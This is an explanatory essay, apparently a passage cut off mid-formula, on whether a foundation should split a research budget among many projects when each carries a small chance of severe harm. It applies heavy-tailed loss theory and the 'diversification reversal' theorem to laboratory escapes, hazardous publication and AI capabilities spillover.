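# Funding many research projects when each carries a small chance of severe harm

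## Research that can do harm, and what spreading the risk means

Most research does not harm the public, but a small part of it could do great damage. A pathogen can escape from a laboratory, a published finding can help an attacker, and work on making artificial intelligence (AI) safer can speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Such work will probably bring a benefit, but it also carries a small chance of a very large loss, most of which would fall on people other than the funder.

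Suppose a foundation has $10 million for research of this kind. It can give the whole sum to one large project, or $1 million each to ten small ones. Each project would probably produce something useful, but each also has a small chance of causing severe harm, meaning harm above a threshold x that the foundation sets in advance, such as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The familiar investing advice to spread one's bets favours the ten small projects, but it depends on how large the losses can get and how a loss changes when the stake shrinks.

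Matt Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, written while he was a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a philanthropist who pays to make scientific institutions work better. Science speeds up, which makes people healthier and richer but also brings forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer new bioweapons. Clancy's preferred estimate is that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The benefits outweighed most of the harms he considered. The result became unclear only when he included catastrophes that end advanced civilisation, and his forecasters disagreed greatly about those. Subject experts put the annual risk of extinction about 140 times as high as superforecasters did (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts).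 Whether ordinary, useful science grants do more good than harm therefore depended on the rarest outcomes, for which there is the least evidence.

### Three routes to harm

The most obvious way research can do harm is through an accident. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out at Pirbright in England, a laboratory site with badly maintained drains. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that governments paid for the slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

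A project can also do harm when nothing goes wrong in the laboratory. One way is hazardous publication, the release of a true finding that others can use to cause harm. In 2012 several research groups produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between mammals. Critics feared both that malicious actors would use the results and that the strains would escape by accident, so a single project can carry more than one kind of risk.

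The third route, capabilities spillover, is specific to AI and occurs when research that aims to make AI safer speeds up general AI capabilities instead, or as well. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes the model a better product, and other developers can build on the method.

Publishing AI safety research can also do harm. *Alignment* techniques are meant to make an AI system do what its developers intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some of them plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they give whoever holds a system fine control over it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) also warns of misuse but rejects a halt to alignment research, because badly aligned systems already hurt people and could do far worse as they gain autonomy. A funder who declines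 to pay for risky safety work therefore still faces some risk.

### Heavy tails

The damage from an accident may be slight or enormous. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists an escape of the SARS virus from a Singapore laboratory in 2003 that led to a single case. In Lanzhou, China, in the summer of 2019, a vaccine plant used expired disinfectant that left *Brucella* bacteria in its waste gas, which drifted over a veterinary institute downwind. By 30 November 2020, 10,528 residents had tested positive for antibodies, according to *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis*. The plant was making vaccine rather than doing research, but research laboratories also depend on effective disinfectant.

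Many quantities, such as human height, vary only within a narrow range. The physicist Mark Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, compares height with the size of towns. The tallest man on record stood 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8, whereas the largest city in the United States has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

Heights roughly follow a bell curve, in which the chance of an outcome collapses as one moves away from the average. A distribution has a heavy tail when very large outcomes are far more likely than a bell curve would allow. The standard model is the Pareto distribution. Measure every loss in units of the smallest possible loss, so that no loss is below 1. The chance that a loss X exceeds x is then

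P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x ≥ 1.

The power α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail, and the differences are very large:

| Tail index α | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 100 | Chance of exceeding 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |

Few real losses follow this formula over their whole range. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) uses a looser definition, P(X > x) = L(x)/x^α, where doubling a very large x hardly changes L(x). Under this definition, only the far end of the distribution has to look like a Pareto.

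### When the mean is infinite

For α above 1, the mean of a Pareto loss is α/(α − 1), which is 2 when α = 2. At α of 1 or less, the mean is infinite. We can see why by sorting the possible losses into bands of 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on. Each band adds roughly its typical loss times its probability to the mean.

At α = 2, moving up a band multiplies the loss by 10 and divides the probability by 100, so the bands' contributions to the expected loss shrink (1.8, 0.18, 0.018 and so on) and add up to 2. At α = 1, the probability falls only tenfold, which cancels the growth in the loss. Every band adds about 2.3, and because there is no last band, the total grows without limit. At α = 0.5, the probability falls by a factor of only 3.2, so each band adds more than the one before it (2.2, 6.8, 21.6 and so on).

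Nobody ever observes an infinite average, of course. As Newman points out, any finite set of measurements has a finite average. That average is just a bad guide to the next set, because it depends on whether the sample happens to contain one gigantic loss. (His exponent is the tail index plus 1, so his threshold for an infinite mean is 2.)

Collecting more data makes matters worse, because the largest of n Pareto losses is typically of the order of n^(1/α). With α = 0.5, the largest of 100 losses is around 10,000, which alone raises the average to about 100. The largest of 10,000 losses is around 100 million, which raises the average to about 10,000. Chen and Wang give the general result that when the mean is infinite, the average of independent losses grows without limit as the sample grows.

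Real harm has a ceiling, since there are only so many people and so much property. This makes the mean finite but not much more informative, because its value depends mostly on where the modeller puts the cap. With α = 0.5, capping losses at a million times the minimum gives a mean of about 2,000 times the minimum, and capping them at ten billion times gives about 200,000. In both cases, half of all losses are below four times the minimum. Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models on similar grounds, arguing that these models often fit the data better and that trimming the tail can give unstable or misleading answers.

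How often such tails occur is less clear. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and from cyber incidents, and below 1 for deaths in pandemics. Newman fitted twelve quantities, and only three (solar flares, wars and family names) had a tail index below 1. He also warns that a power law is only one of several shapes that can fit widely scattered data. None of these estimates is about research projects, so they suggest only that an infinite mean is a serious possibility for the kinds of disaster that research might set off.

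Because the mean loss can be infinite, risk managers also use Value-at-Risk, the loss that outcomes exceed only with a stated small probability. It stays finite however heavy the tail is. For a Pareto loss and a probability of 1%, Value-at-Risk is 10 at α = 2, 100 at α = 1 and 10,000 at α = 0.5. A funder who worries about severe harm does the reverse, fixing a loss x and asking how likely the damage is to exceed it.

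### The usual case for diversification

Spreading money across investments reduces risk because good luck in some offsets bad luck in others. If a fixed sum is divided equally among n independent investments with the same prospects, the expected return does not change, but the variance, the usual measure of spread, falls to 1/n of what it would be with one. With 100 investments, the typical deviation from the expected return is a tenth as large.

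The economist Paul Samuelson (1967) proved more generally that anyone averse to risk does best by dividing the money equally, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that its variance is finite. He could relax the assumption that the investments were independent, so long as they were interchangeable and did not move in lockstep, but he still needed finite variance. Under the Cauchy distribution, which has a tail index of 1, splitting the money equally between two investments carries the same risk as putting it all in one, and he noted a heavier-tailed case in which splitting it is worse.

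The basic argument for spreading risk does not require finite variance. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) shows that when the mean is finite, a portfolio of independent risks varies less than a bet of the same total size on one of them picked at random. When the mean is infinite, the outcomes have no common average to cluster around, and for Pareto losses, splitting the exposure makes large losses more likely. This result is known as the diversification reversal.

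According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), adding a security to a portfolio steadies it in the same way that adding an observation steadies a sample average. If an average of 10,000 observations is no steadier than an average of 100, there is little reason to expect a longer list of investments to be steadier than a short one.

### Splitting a budget and adding projects

People use "diversify" to mean either splitting a fixed total into smaller stakes or adding more risks at full size. Samuelson illustrates the difference in *Risk and Uncertainty* with a bet he once offered colleagues over lunch. On a single coin toss, they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused but said he would accept a hundred such tosses, because the law of averages would then be on his side.

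A hundred tosses make an overall loss very unlikely (below 1%), but they also raise the most the colleague could lose from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for a hundred tosses at a hundredth of the stakes, $2 against $1, so that he could never lose more than the original $100. Insurance works the same way. A company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles the range of its possible losses. Dividing those losses among more owners is what protects the owners.

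The foundation with $10 million splits its risk if it divides that sum among ten projects, and adds risks if it keeps the first $10 million project and finds $90 million for nine more. In a coin toss, a $1 stake can lose only $1, but a smaller research grant does not always mean less harm. A laboratory with a tenth of the grant may keep the same virus in its freezer as the large laboratory would have, and if the virus gets out, the smaller grant does not make the outbreak a tenth of the size. A funder who divides her money among ten such laboratories may therefore add nine risks while believing that she has split one.

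She may still be right to do it, since ten projects may also bring far more benefit than one. That depends on whether the chance of at least one severe harm rises faster than the expected benefit as the number of projects grows. Clancy calls his own version of the dilemma "a question of magnitudes", and the magnitudes are hard to estimate, especially for the benefits. After the dispute over the bird flu experiments, the US government commissioned the firm Gryphon Scientific to weigh their risks and benefits. The firm put numbers on the risk of an accident but described the benefits only in words. Farquhar and colleagues do not think this was an oversight. A laboratory accident has to set off a series of events to start a pandemic, and analysts can roughly estimate the probability of each event. They often cannot even list the possible findings of research, which is part of the reason for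 doing it.

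## Why spreading losses can make large ones more likely

Suppose the foundation can split its risk fully, so that a project with a tenth of the money does a tenth of the harm when something goes wrong. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less, ten small projects are more likely than one large project to cause total losses above the foundation's threshold, for any threshold above the smallest possible loss.

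Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved this result. They take n independent losses X₁, …, Xₙ with the same Pareto distribution and give them positive weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. (Ten equal projects would each have a weight of 1/10.) If α is at most 1, then for every x above 1,

P(w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ > x) > P(X₁ > x).

The left-hand side is the chance that the weighted average exceeds x, and the right-hand side is the chance that a single full-size loss does. Economists call this relation *first-order stochastic dominance*. It is the strongest of the common ways to rank two risks because it does not depend on how cautious the decision-maker is. Anyone who prefers a smaller loss to a larger one should prefer the single loss, as long as they can put a finite value on both options.

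The size of the effect depends on α. The table compares a single loss with the average of two, at a threshold of 10:

| Tail index α | Chance that a single loss exceeds 10 | Chance that the average of two exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.6% |

Spreading losses can also raise Value-at-Risk. At α = 0.5 and a 1% probability of exceedance, it is 10,000 for a single loss and about 20,000 for the average of two.

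Splitting the exposure further makes a large loss more likely. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, showed that an equal split among ten such losses is more likely to exceed any given threshold than an equal split among nine, and so on down to one, so the chance is lowest with a single project. If the outcomes are gains instead of losses, spreading is better because it makes a very large payoff more likely.

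### The proof for two losses

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two losses with α = 1. Each is at least 1, and each exceeds a value y with probability 1/y.

Y₂ can push the average past x without any help from Y₁. Even if Y₁ takes its smallest value, 1, the average reaches x once Y₂ reaches

δ = (x − w₁)/w₂,

which happens with probability 1/δ. If Y₂ falls short of δ, then Y₁ may still be large enough without help from Y₂. For that it has to reach (x − w₂)/w₁, which happens with probability w₁/(x − w₂). The losses are independent, so

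P(average > x) ≥ 1/δ + (1 − 1/δ) × w₁/(x − w₂).

Replacing x − w₂ with the larger number x makes the right-hand side smaller, and what remains simplifies neatly:

1/δ + (1 − 1/δ) × w₁/x = (1/x) × [(x − w₁)/δ + w₁] = (1/x) × (w₂ + w₁) = 1/x.

A single loss exceeds x with probability exactly 1/x, so the average is more likely to exceed x than a single loss is.

With equal weights and x = 10, δ is 19. Y₂ reaches 19 with probability 1/19, or 5.3%. In the other 94.7% of cases Y₁ still has a 5.3% chance of reaching 19, which adds 5.0%. That makes 10.2%, already more than the 10% for a single loss. The rest comes from cases where neither loss reaches 19 but both are fairly large, such as 12 and 15. For equal weights, integrating over all the possibilities gives the exact answer:

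P(average > x) = 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²).

The term 1/x is the chance that a single loss exceeds x, and the other term is how much splitting adds to that chance. At x = 10, splitting adds 1.5 percentage points, raising the chance from 10% to 11.5%.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang extend the proof to more losses by adding them one at a time. They extend it from α = 1 to heavier tails by using the fact that a Pareto loss with a lower α is a convex function of one with α = 1. For example, a loss with α = 0.5 is the square of one with α = 1. The average of two squares is never less than the square of the average (for 1 and 9, it is 41 against 25). The average of two losses with α = 0.5 is therefore at least the square of the average of the corresponding losses with α = 1, so the inequality still holds.

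Chen and Shneer (2025), in *Risk aggregation and stochastic dominance for a class of heavy-tailed distributions*, give a proof only a few lines long. They measure every loss from its minimum and count only the cases where at least one weighted loss passes the threshold by itself, ignoring those where several moderate losses add up. In the example this gives the same 10.2%. The argument also works for several other infinite-mean distributions that insurers use, so the reversal is not limited to the Pareto distribution.

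### Smaller losses, more often

Splitting makes each loss smaller, but more losses can occur. The tail index determines which effect is larger.

If a Pareto loss is cut in half, the original loss must exceed 2x for the halved loss to exceed a large threshold x. The chance of that is 2^(−α) times the chance that the original exceeds x. At α = 2, the chance falls to a quarter, so two half-sized losses together are about half as likely to exceed x as the original. At α = 1, it falls to a half, so the two together are about as likely to exceed x as the original. At α = 0.5, it falls only to 71%, so they are about 1.4 times as likely.

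The same reasoning works for any n. The average of n losses exceeds x when their total exceeds nx. With tails this heavy, as Chen and Shneer note, the largest loss dominates the total, so at high thresholds the total passes nx almost only when one of the losses does so by itself. There are n losses, and each exceeds nx with probability (nx)^(−α). Hence

P(average > x) ≈ n × (nx)^(−α) = n^(1−α) × x^(−α).

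A single loss exceeds x with probability x^(−α), so splitting the exposure among n smaller losses multiplies the chance of a large loss by about n^(1−α). The factor n comes from the extra opportunities for harm, and n^(−α) comes from the smaller size of each loss. Splitting among 100 losses makes a large loss 10 times as likely when α = 0.5 and one-tenth as likely when α = 1.5.

When the tail index α is 1, the ratio is 1, so the penalty for spreading losses fades at high thresholds. The average of two losses exceeds 100 with probability 1.03%, compared with 1% for a single loss. At high thresholds, splitting therefore makes little difference to a funder whose losses have a tail index near 1, but a large difference if the index is 0.5.

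### Projects that usually do no harm

Most research projects do no harm, but a Pareto loss is never below 1, so using the distribution alone would imply that every project causes some. A model of research harm therefore needs a triggering event, such as an escape or a misuse. If the event occurs, the loss follows the Pareto distribution. Otherwise, the loss is zero.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved that the reversal also holds in this setting. The size of each loss must be independent of the triggers, and the comparison must be fair: the single project's trigger probability has to equal the weighted average of the others'. If all the projects have the same trigger probability, this condition holds automatically. (The triggers may depend on one another, a complication for later.)

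Suppose each project has a 1% chance of a triggering event, and the foundation wants to keep the total loss below 100. With one project at full size and α = 0.5, the chance of exceeding 100 is 1% × 100^(−0.5), or 0.1%. Among four projects, each loss counts for only a quarter, so an unscaled loss has to exceed 400. That has a probability of 5% once the event occurs. Four projects, each with a 1% chance of an event and then a 5% chance of a large enough loss, give 0.2%. The table adds a split among 100 projects and a lighter tail:

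| Projects sharing the exposure | Chance of any harm | Chance of exceeding 100, α = 0.5 | Chance of exceeding 100, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.2% | 0.0005% |
| 100 | 63% | about 1% | 0.0001% |

Whatever the value of α, the foundation is 63 times as likely to see some harm from 100 small projects as from one large one. Funding the small projects makes a loss above 100 only a tenth as likely when α = 1.5, but more likely when α = 0.5. All these figures assume that harm shrinks in proportion to a project's share of the money, which it may not.

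Vincent proved that the increase at low thresholds is general. For any independent, non-negative losses, heavy-tailed or not, there is a range of thresholds starting at zero within which the diversified portfolio is at least as likely to exceed the threshold as one loss picked at random. Even without triggering events, the average of two Pareto losses with α = 2 has a 55% chance of exceeding 1.5, compared with 44% for a single loss, but the single loss is more likely to exceed 10.

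Vincent therefore treats the diversification reversal as the extreme case of an ordinary effect, which is that spreading a risk always makes some small losses more likely. Usually there is a threshold above which spreading makes losses less likely, but for Pareto losses with infinite mean there is no such threshold.

### Why the mean has to be infinite

If the mean loss is finite, splitting can raise the chance of exceeding some thresholds only if it lowers the chance of exceeding others. The mean of a loss X that is never negative equals the area under the curve of P(X > x) plotted against x. A weighted average of losses with the same distribution has the same mean as a single loss, so the two curves enclose the same area. The curve for the average therefore cannot lie above the curve for the single loss at some thresholds without lying below it at others.

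When the mean is infinite, both areas are infinite, so the argument no longer rules anything out. Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved a stronger form of the finite-mean result, which holds whether or not the losses are independent. If losses have the same distribution and a finite mean, their average can be at least as likely as a single loss to exceed each threshold only if all the losses are always equal, in which case splitting changes nothing.

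An infinite mean makes the reversal possible but does not guarantee it. The St. Petersburg lottery is a counterexample. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, which gives it an infinite mean. If the payouts are losses, a single one is at least 8 with probability 25%. Chen, Hu and colleagues calculated that the average of three is at least 8 with probability 23.8%, so a three-way split makes that outcome slightly less likely. Splitting between two, four, or any other power of two never lowers the chance of exceeding any threshold.

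### From Samuelson to the one-basket theorem

Samuelson noticed in 1967 that splitting could increase risk, but he treated this only as an exception to his theorem. In 2002 Embrechts and two co-authors gave an explicit formula for two Pareto losses with α = 0.5. The economist Rustam Ibragimov went much further in his 2005 Yale doctoral dissertation, which dealt with *stable* distributions. Adding independent copies of a stable risk changes the scale of the distribution but not its shape.

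Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, give the property that makes these distributions convenient. The average of n independent stable risks, centred on zero, has the same distribution as a single risk multiplied by

n^(1/α − 1).

At α = 2 (the bell curve), the multiplier is 1/√n, the usual benefit of diversification. At α = 1, it is 1, as in Samuelson's Cauchy example. At α = 0.5, it is n, so the average of ten risks behaves like one risk ten times as large.

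Ibragimov proved that splitting symmetric risks, which can be gains as well as losses, makes extreme outcomes more likely in both directions. He also proved that splitting stable risks that can only be losses makes the loss more likely to exceed any given threshold. Chen, Embrechts and Wang later proved the same relation for Pareto losses, which Ibragimov's proof did not cover because Pareto distributions are not stable.

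Other researchers had shown that the reversal holds for Pareto-like losses in the limit of very high thresholds. That result was of little use to a funder because it did not specify how high the threshold must be. Under the 2022 theorem, the reversal holds for exact Pareto losses at any threshold above the minimum loss. Chen, Hu and colleagues then considered the more realistic case of losses that follow the Pareto formula only above some level c. Splitting a total exposure of 1 among such losses makes the total loss more likely to exceed each threshold above c. A foundation therefore does not need to know the distribution of small accidents, provided that its threshold for severe harm is above c.

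Vincent's contribution, the *one-basket theorem*, drops the requirement that all the losses have the same distribution. The alternative to splitting is then to put the full exposure on one loss, choosing it at random with probabilities equal to the weights. Take a weight w between 0 and 1. Vincent's condition is that shrinking a loss to a fraction w of its size never reduces the chance of exceeding a threshold by more than that same factor:

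P(wX > x) ≥ w × P(X > x), for every x ≥ 0.

If each loss passes this test at its own weight, and at the combined weight of every smaller group that includes it, then for any threshold, the diversified portfolio is at least as likely as the random bet to exceed it. Pareto losses with α of 1 or less pass at all weights, even if some have heavier tails or larger minimum losses than others. The theorem therefore covers a foundation that divides its exposure to such losses among quite different kinds of project. Because the test applies to particular weights, the theorem can also cover losses that pass at only some weights, such as the St. Petersburg lottery, which passes at a half, a quarter or an eighth but not at a third.

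### Losses with a ceiling

Real harm has a ceiling, so its mean is finite. Spreading the risk across many projects therefore cannot make every threshold of harm more likely to be passed, but it can still do so for some.

Ibragimov and Walden showed that, for any given loss threshold, splitting still raises the chance of passing it when each risk has a ceiling, as long as the ceiling is high enough. They studied symmetric stable risks with α below 1 and cut each off at a worst case a. Without the ceiling, splitting raises the chance of passing the threshold by some fixed amount. The ceiling can change the outcome only if at least one risk would have exceeded a, and the chance of that shrinks towards zero as a grows. Once a is large enough, the ceiling lowers the chance of passing the threshold by less than splitting raises it, so the diversified portfolio is still more likely to pass it.

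They also calculated worst cases that are certain to be large enough. Their table uses α = 0.85, about the value that Chen and Wang report for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. At the 1% level, a worst case of 2,672 times Value-at-Risk is enough for two risks, and 24,728 times is enough for 35. If Value-at-Risk were 1,000 deaths, a worst case of about 2.7 million deaths would be enough for two risks, and about 25 million for 35.

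These figures overstate how large the worst case must be for the reversal to occur. Ibragimov and Walden used Chebyshev's inequality, a crude general bound, to limit the chance that a risk exceeds the ceiling. They also used the harm from splitting between two risks, which is smaller, in place of the harm from splitting among 35. A worst case that fails their test may still be large enough, and they warn that the true requirement could be considerably lower.

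The ceiling required is much lower for Pareto losses, which are never negative. Suppose the foundation splits its exposure equally among n projects, and each loss is capped at a before it is divided by n. If a is more than n times the threshold x, a project that hits its ceiling still exceeds the threshold by itself, because a/n is more than x. The cap then makes no difference to whether the total exceeds x. A worst case just above twice the threshold is enough for two projects, and just above 35 times is enough for 35. Symmetric risks need a higher ceiling because a gain on one can cancel a loss on another, so the figures for the two cases are not directly comparable. The Pareto case is closer to research accidents, since death tolls are never negative either.

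The ceiling limits how far the reversal goes. If each loss in the example with a 1% chance of a triggering event, α = 0.5 and a threshold of 100 has a ceiling of 20,000 before scaling, splitting among 100 projects still raises the chance of passing the threshold from 0.1% to about 1%. Among 1,000 projects, however, no single loss can contribute more than 20, so at least six projects must go badly wrong together to pass the threshold, and the chance of that is below one in a million. Splitting therefore raises the risk up to a point and then greatly reduces it, a pattern that Ibragimov and Walden also describe. A foundation that can fund only a few dozen projects may never get past that point.

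### What a risk-averse funder prefers

If each loss is capped, Samuelson's theorem applies again, and anyone strictly risk-averse at every level of loss should split the exposure equally. This is compatible with the reversal because the two results concern different parts of the distribution.

When two losses each have α = 1 and a ceiling of 100, their average exceeds 10 with probability 11.5%, compared with 10% for a single loss. But the average exceeds 60 with probability only 0.1%, compared with 1.7%, because both losses have to be large. The probability of the full loss of 100 falls from 1% with one loss to 0.01% with two. The expected loss is 5.6 either way, so a funder who considers only expected deaths is indifferent. A risk-averse funder minds each extra unit of loss more than the one before, so the lower chance of the very worst outcomes matters more to her than the higher chance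 of exceeding 10.

However high the ceiling on losses, splitting always helps in some region near it, and a strictly risk-averse person gives that region enough weight to prefer splitting. Chen, Embrechts and Wang point out that without a ceiling, a risk-averse person's expected utility is minus infinity for both the single loss and the average, so expected utility cannot rank them.

The effect of a ceiling on losses also depends on whether it applies to each project or to the total. If each project has its own ceiling, a project with half the exposure can do at most half of the worst possible damage. But the ceiling may instead apply to the total, as it would if any one project could, at the extreme, kill everyone. Without a ceiling, the average of two losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given threshold, and capping both at the same total doesn't change this for thresholds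 below the ceiling. With α = 1 and a ceiling of 100 on the total, splitting between two projects raises the expected loss from 5.6 to 6.3. A funder should then prefer one project, whether it is risk-averse or only counts expected deaths. Ibragimov and Walden show similarly, for the symmetric risks they study, that risk-averse investors do not gain from diversifying if the ceiling applies to the outcome of the whole portfolio.

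Even with separate ceilings, the case for splitting depends on strict risk aversion at extreme losses, meaning that the hundred-millionth unit of loss must hurt more than the ninety-millionth. Ibragimov and Walden doubt that this holds for real decision-makers. Experiments behind prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, suggest that people often become less sensitive to further losses as losses mount. Limited liability has a similar effect, because a company that has lost everything it owns cannot lose more.

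In either case, utility becomes convex at extreme losses, so each further unit of loss reduces it by less than the one before. Ibragimov and Walden proved that this can reverse the investor's choice even if the convexity begins only at a very large loss. For any number of risks, there is a ceiling and a utility function, risk-averse up to that point, for which the investor prefers one risk to an equal split.

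A foundation could have such preferences without being careless. If it considers only its own lawsuits and reputation, its losses stop growing with the size of an accident long before the public's do. A foundation that judges its portfolio solely by the chance of causing more than 1,000 deaths has similar preferences, because under that rule an accident that kills 2,000 people counts the same as one that kills two million.

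## How harm changes with the size and number of projects

In the theorem, the weights multiply the losses, so a project with a tenth of the money does exactly a tenth of the harm. Most financial stakes work this way. Someone who owns half as many shares in a company loses half as much when it fails. Vincent gives the example of a *quota-share treaty*, in which a reinsurer agrees to pay a fixed fraction of every claim.

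If a research team discovers how to make a virus spread more easily, an attacker can use the method whether the team spent $1 million or $10 million finding it. Halving the grant may make the discovery less likely, but it does not halve the harm the published method could cause.

The theorem also assumes that the choice does not affect which losses occur. Chen, Embrechts and Wang describe it as a choice between keeping one's own loss and pooling it with other people's. The same accidents happen either way, and pooling only changes who pays for them. A foundation's choice, however, can change how many accidents are possible, because some of the laboratories it turns down will never do the work. Paying only a tenth of the cost of each of ten full-size projects does not help the public either, because an outbreak from any of them would be as large as if the foundation had paid the full cost.

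No published work seems to apply the diversification reversal to harm from research. Chen, Embrechts and Wang mention research and development only as a source of profits, for which a heavy tail makes spreading money across projects attractive. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that this may explain why venture capital firms back so many start-ups. *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020) comes closer to the subject, arguing that the usual reasons for expecting a few charitable projects to do enormous good are also reasons for expecting a few to do enormous harm. It covers how bad a project can be, but not what happens when a donor divides a budget. The rule derived here therefore extends the theorem and has no published test.

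### A rule for splitting a budget

When a project shrinks, two things can change: the chance of a triggering event and the size of the harm that follows. Suppose that a single project with the whole budget has a triggering event with probability p, and that the resulting harm X exceeds a high threshold x with probability x^(−α). For a project with a share s of the budget, let

trigger probability = p × s^λ

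harm = s^κ × X.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the chance of a triggering event depends on funding, and κ (kappa) does the same for the size of the harm. If the exponent is 0, funding makes no difference, and if it is 1, the chance or harm is proportional to funding. At 0.5, it is proportional to the square root of funding, so a project with a quarter of the money has half the chance of a triggering event, or does half the harm.

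The smaller project causes severe harm if its triggering event occurs and X is larger than x/s^κ. Its hazard is therefore

q(s) = p × s^λ × (x/s^κ)^(−α) = p × x^(−α) × s^(λ+κα).

The first part, p × x^(−α), is the hazard of the single large project. If n projects share the money equally, s is 1/n, and each has n^(−λ−κα) times that hazard. There are n of them, so splitting multiplies the chance of severe harm by about

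n × n^(−λ−κα) = n^(1−λ−κα).

Splitting raises the chance of severe harm if λ + κα is below 1, and lowers it if λ + κα is above 1.

The rule assumes that severe harm is rare, because probabilities can be added together only when they are small. Ten projects that each carry a 10% chance of severe harm have a 65% chance of causing at least one, not the 100% that addition would give. The rule also assumes that the harms are independent, which they are not if the projects share a supplier or a mistaken theory.

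Finally, the threshold must be high enough that a single project accounts for passing it, and that the power law holds there. The formula uses only one property of the tail: multiplying a very high threshold by a factor *a* multiplies the chance of exceeding it by *a*^(−α). *There is a VaR beyond usual approximations* (2013) states this property as a definition. When λ = 0 and κ = 1, the multiplier becomes n^(1−α), the factor already derived for financial losses.

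Grants usually differ in size, so the multiplier is calculated by raising each project's share of the budget to the power λ + κα and adding the results. Chen, Hu and colleagues use the two-project financial version, w^α + (1 − w)^α, in one of their proofs. If λ + κα is 0.5, an even split between two projects multiplies the chance of severe harm by 1.41, and a split of 90% and 10% multiplies it by 1.26. The project with 10% of the budget has 32% of the hazard of a project that receives everything.

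### Four cases

The table shows what happens to the chance of severe harm when a funder splits one budget equally among ten projects.

| How harm depends on funding | λ | κ | Change at α = 0.5 | Change at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial stake: the loss shrinks with the money | 0 | 1 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| Indivisible finding: funding affects neither chance nor size | 0 | 0 | 10 times | 10 times |
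| Accidents in proportion to laboratory hours | 1 | 0 | no change | no change |
| Chance grows with the square root of funding | 0.5 | 0 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

The tail index matters only in the first row. When κ is 0, a small project's harm is as large as a big project's, so the shape of the tail does not affect the comparison.

Some research does behave like a financial stake. Suppose a funder tests ten drugs on 100 volunteers each instead of one drug on 1,000. A smaller trial does not make a drug less likely to be poisonous, but the drug can poison at most 100 people instead of 1,000. Because such a trial cannot harm more people than it enrolls, the tail of its harm distribution is not very heavy. The largest disasters come from things that spread beyond the project, such as an infection or a method that other people copy, and the size of the original grant has little effect on how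 far they spread. Research is therefore unlikely to combine a heavy tail with a κ of 1. The original theorem needs both, so it will seldom apply literally. Splitting a budget among more projects can still raise the chance of severe harm, but usually because the harm each project can cause does not shrink with its funding.

The third row of the table is the natural starting point for laboratory escapes. A technician who handles a virus for 1,000 hours has roughly ten times as many chances to spill it as one who handles it for 100 hours. If ten laboratories divide the same hours among them, the total number of chances stays the same. The severity of any outbreak depends on the virus.

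Some of the risk does not depend on hours, though. Every laboratory that stores the virus has a freezer that can fail and drains that can leak. Suppose half of a large laboratory's hazard comes from the hours worked and half from having the virus on site. Each of the ten small laboratories has a tenth of the first half and all of the second, or 55% of the large laboratory's hazard, so together they have 5.5 times its hazard. Small laboratories may also have less to spend on training and maintenance. If that makes a small laboratory more likely to have an escape than a large one, λ is negative, and splitting the work among ten laboratories raises the chance of an escape more than tenfold.

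Hazardous publication is closer to the second row or the fourth. If a modest grant is enough to make a dangerous discovery, ten modest grants for different lines of work create ten chances to make one. More often, extra money improves the odds of a discovery but with diminishing returns, because teams try the most promising experiments first. Under the square-root version, a team with a tenth of the money has 32% of the chance that a team with all of it would have. The multiplier assumes that the ten teams would make different discoveries. If they are all looking for the same one, the second team to publish it adds little harm.

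Some discoveries are also too expensive for small teams. If engineering a particular strain costs $5 million, ten teams with $1 million each will not produce it, so splitting the budget removes both the hazard and the work's intended benefit. No single value of λ describes this threshold, so a funder who knows the minimum cost should use it directly.

The harm from capabilities spillover could be proportional to a project's funding, independent of it, or anywhere in between. If each safety paper speeds up AI development a little, a project with a tenth of the money may contribute about a tenth of the speed-up, as in the financial case. But if the spillover comes from one training method that every developer can copy, a small project that finds the method would cause as much harm as a large one.

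### When a milder tail is enough

Financial losses can produce the reversal at every threshold only if their mean is infinite. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*, credit Imamura and Kato with a version of this result for losses that may have different distributions: if the means are finite, Value-at-Risk can be superadditive at every probability level only when all the losses rise and fall in lockstep. Superadditive means that the Value-at-Risk of the total is never lower than the sum of the separate Values-at-Risk. This seems to limit the practical importance of the reversal. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) derives the reversal for an investor who spreads money over catastrophic assets, but adds that such models "may not be practically relevant".

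The objection is weaker for research. Splitting a financial stake leaves a finite expected loss unchanged, but splitting a research budget can increase it. When the mean is finite, splitting multiplies the expected harm by

n^(1−λ−κ),

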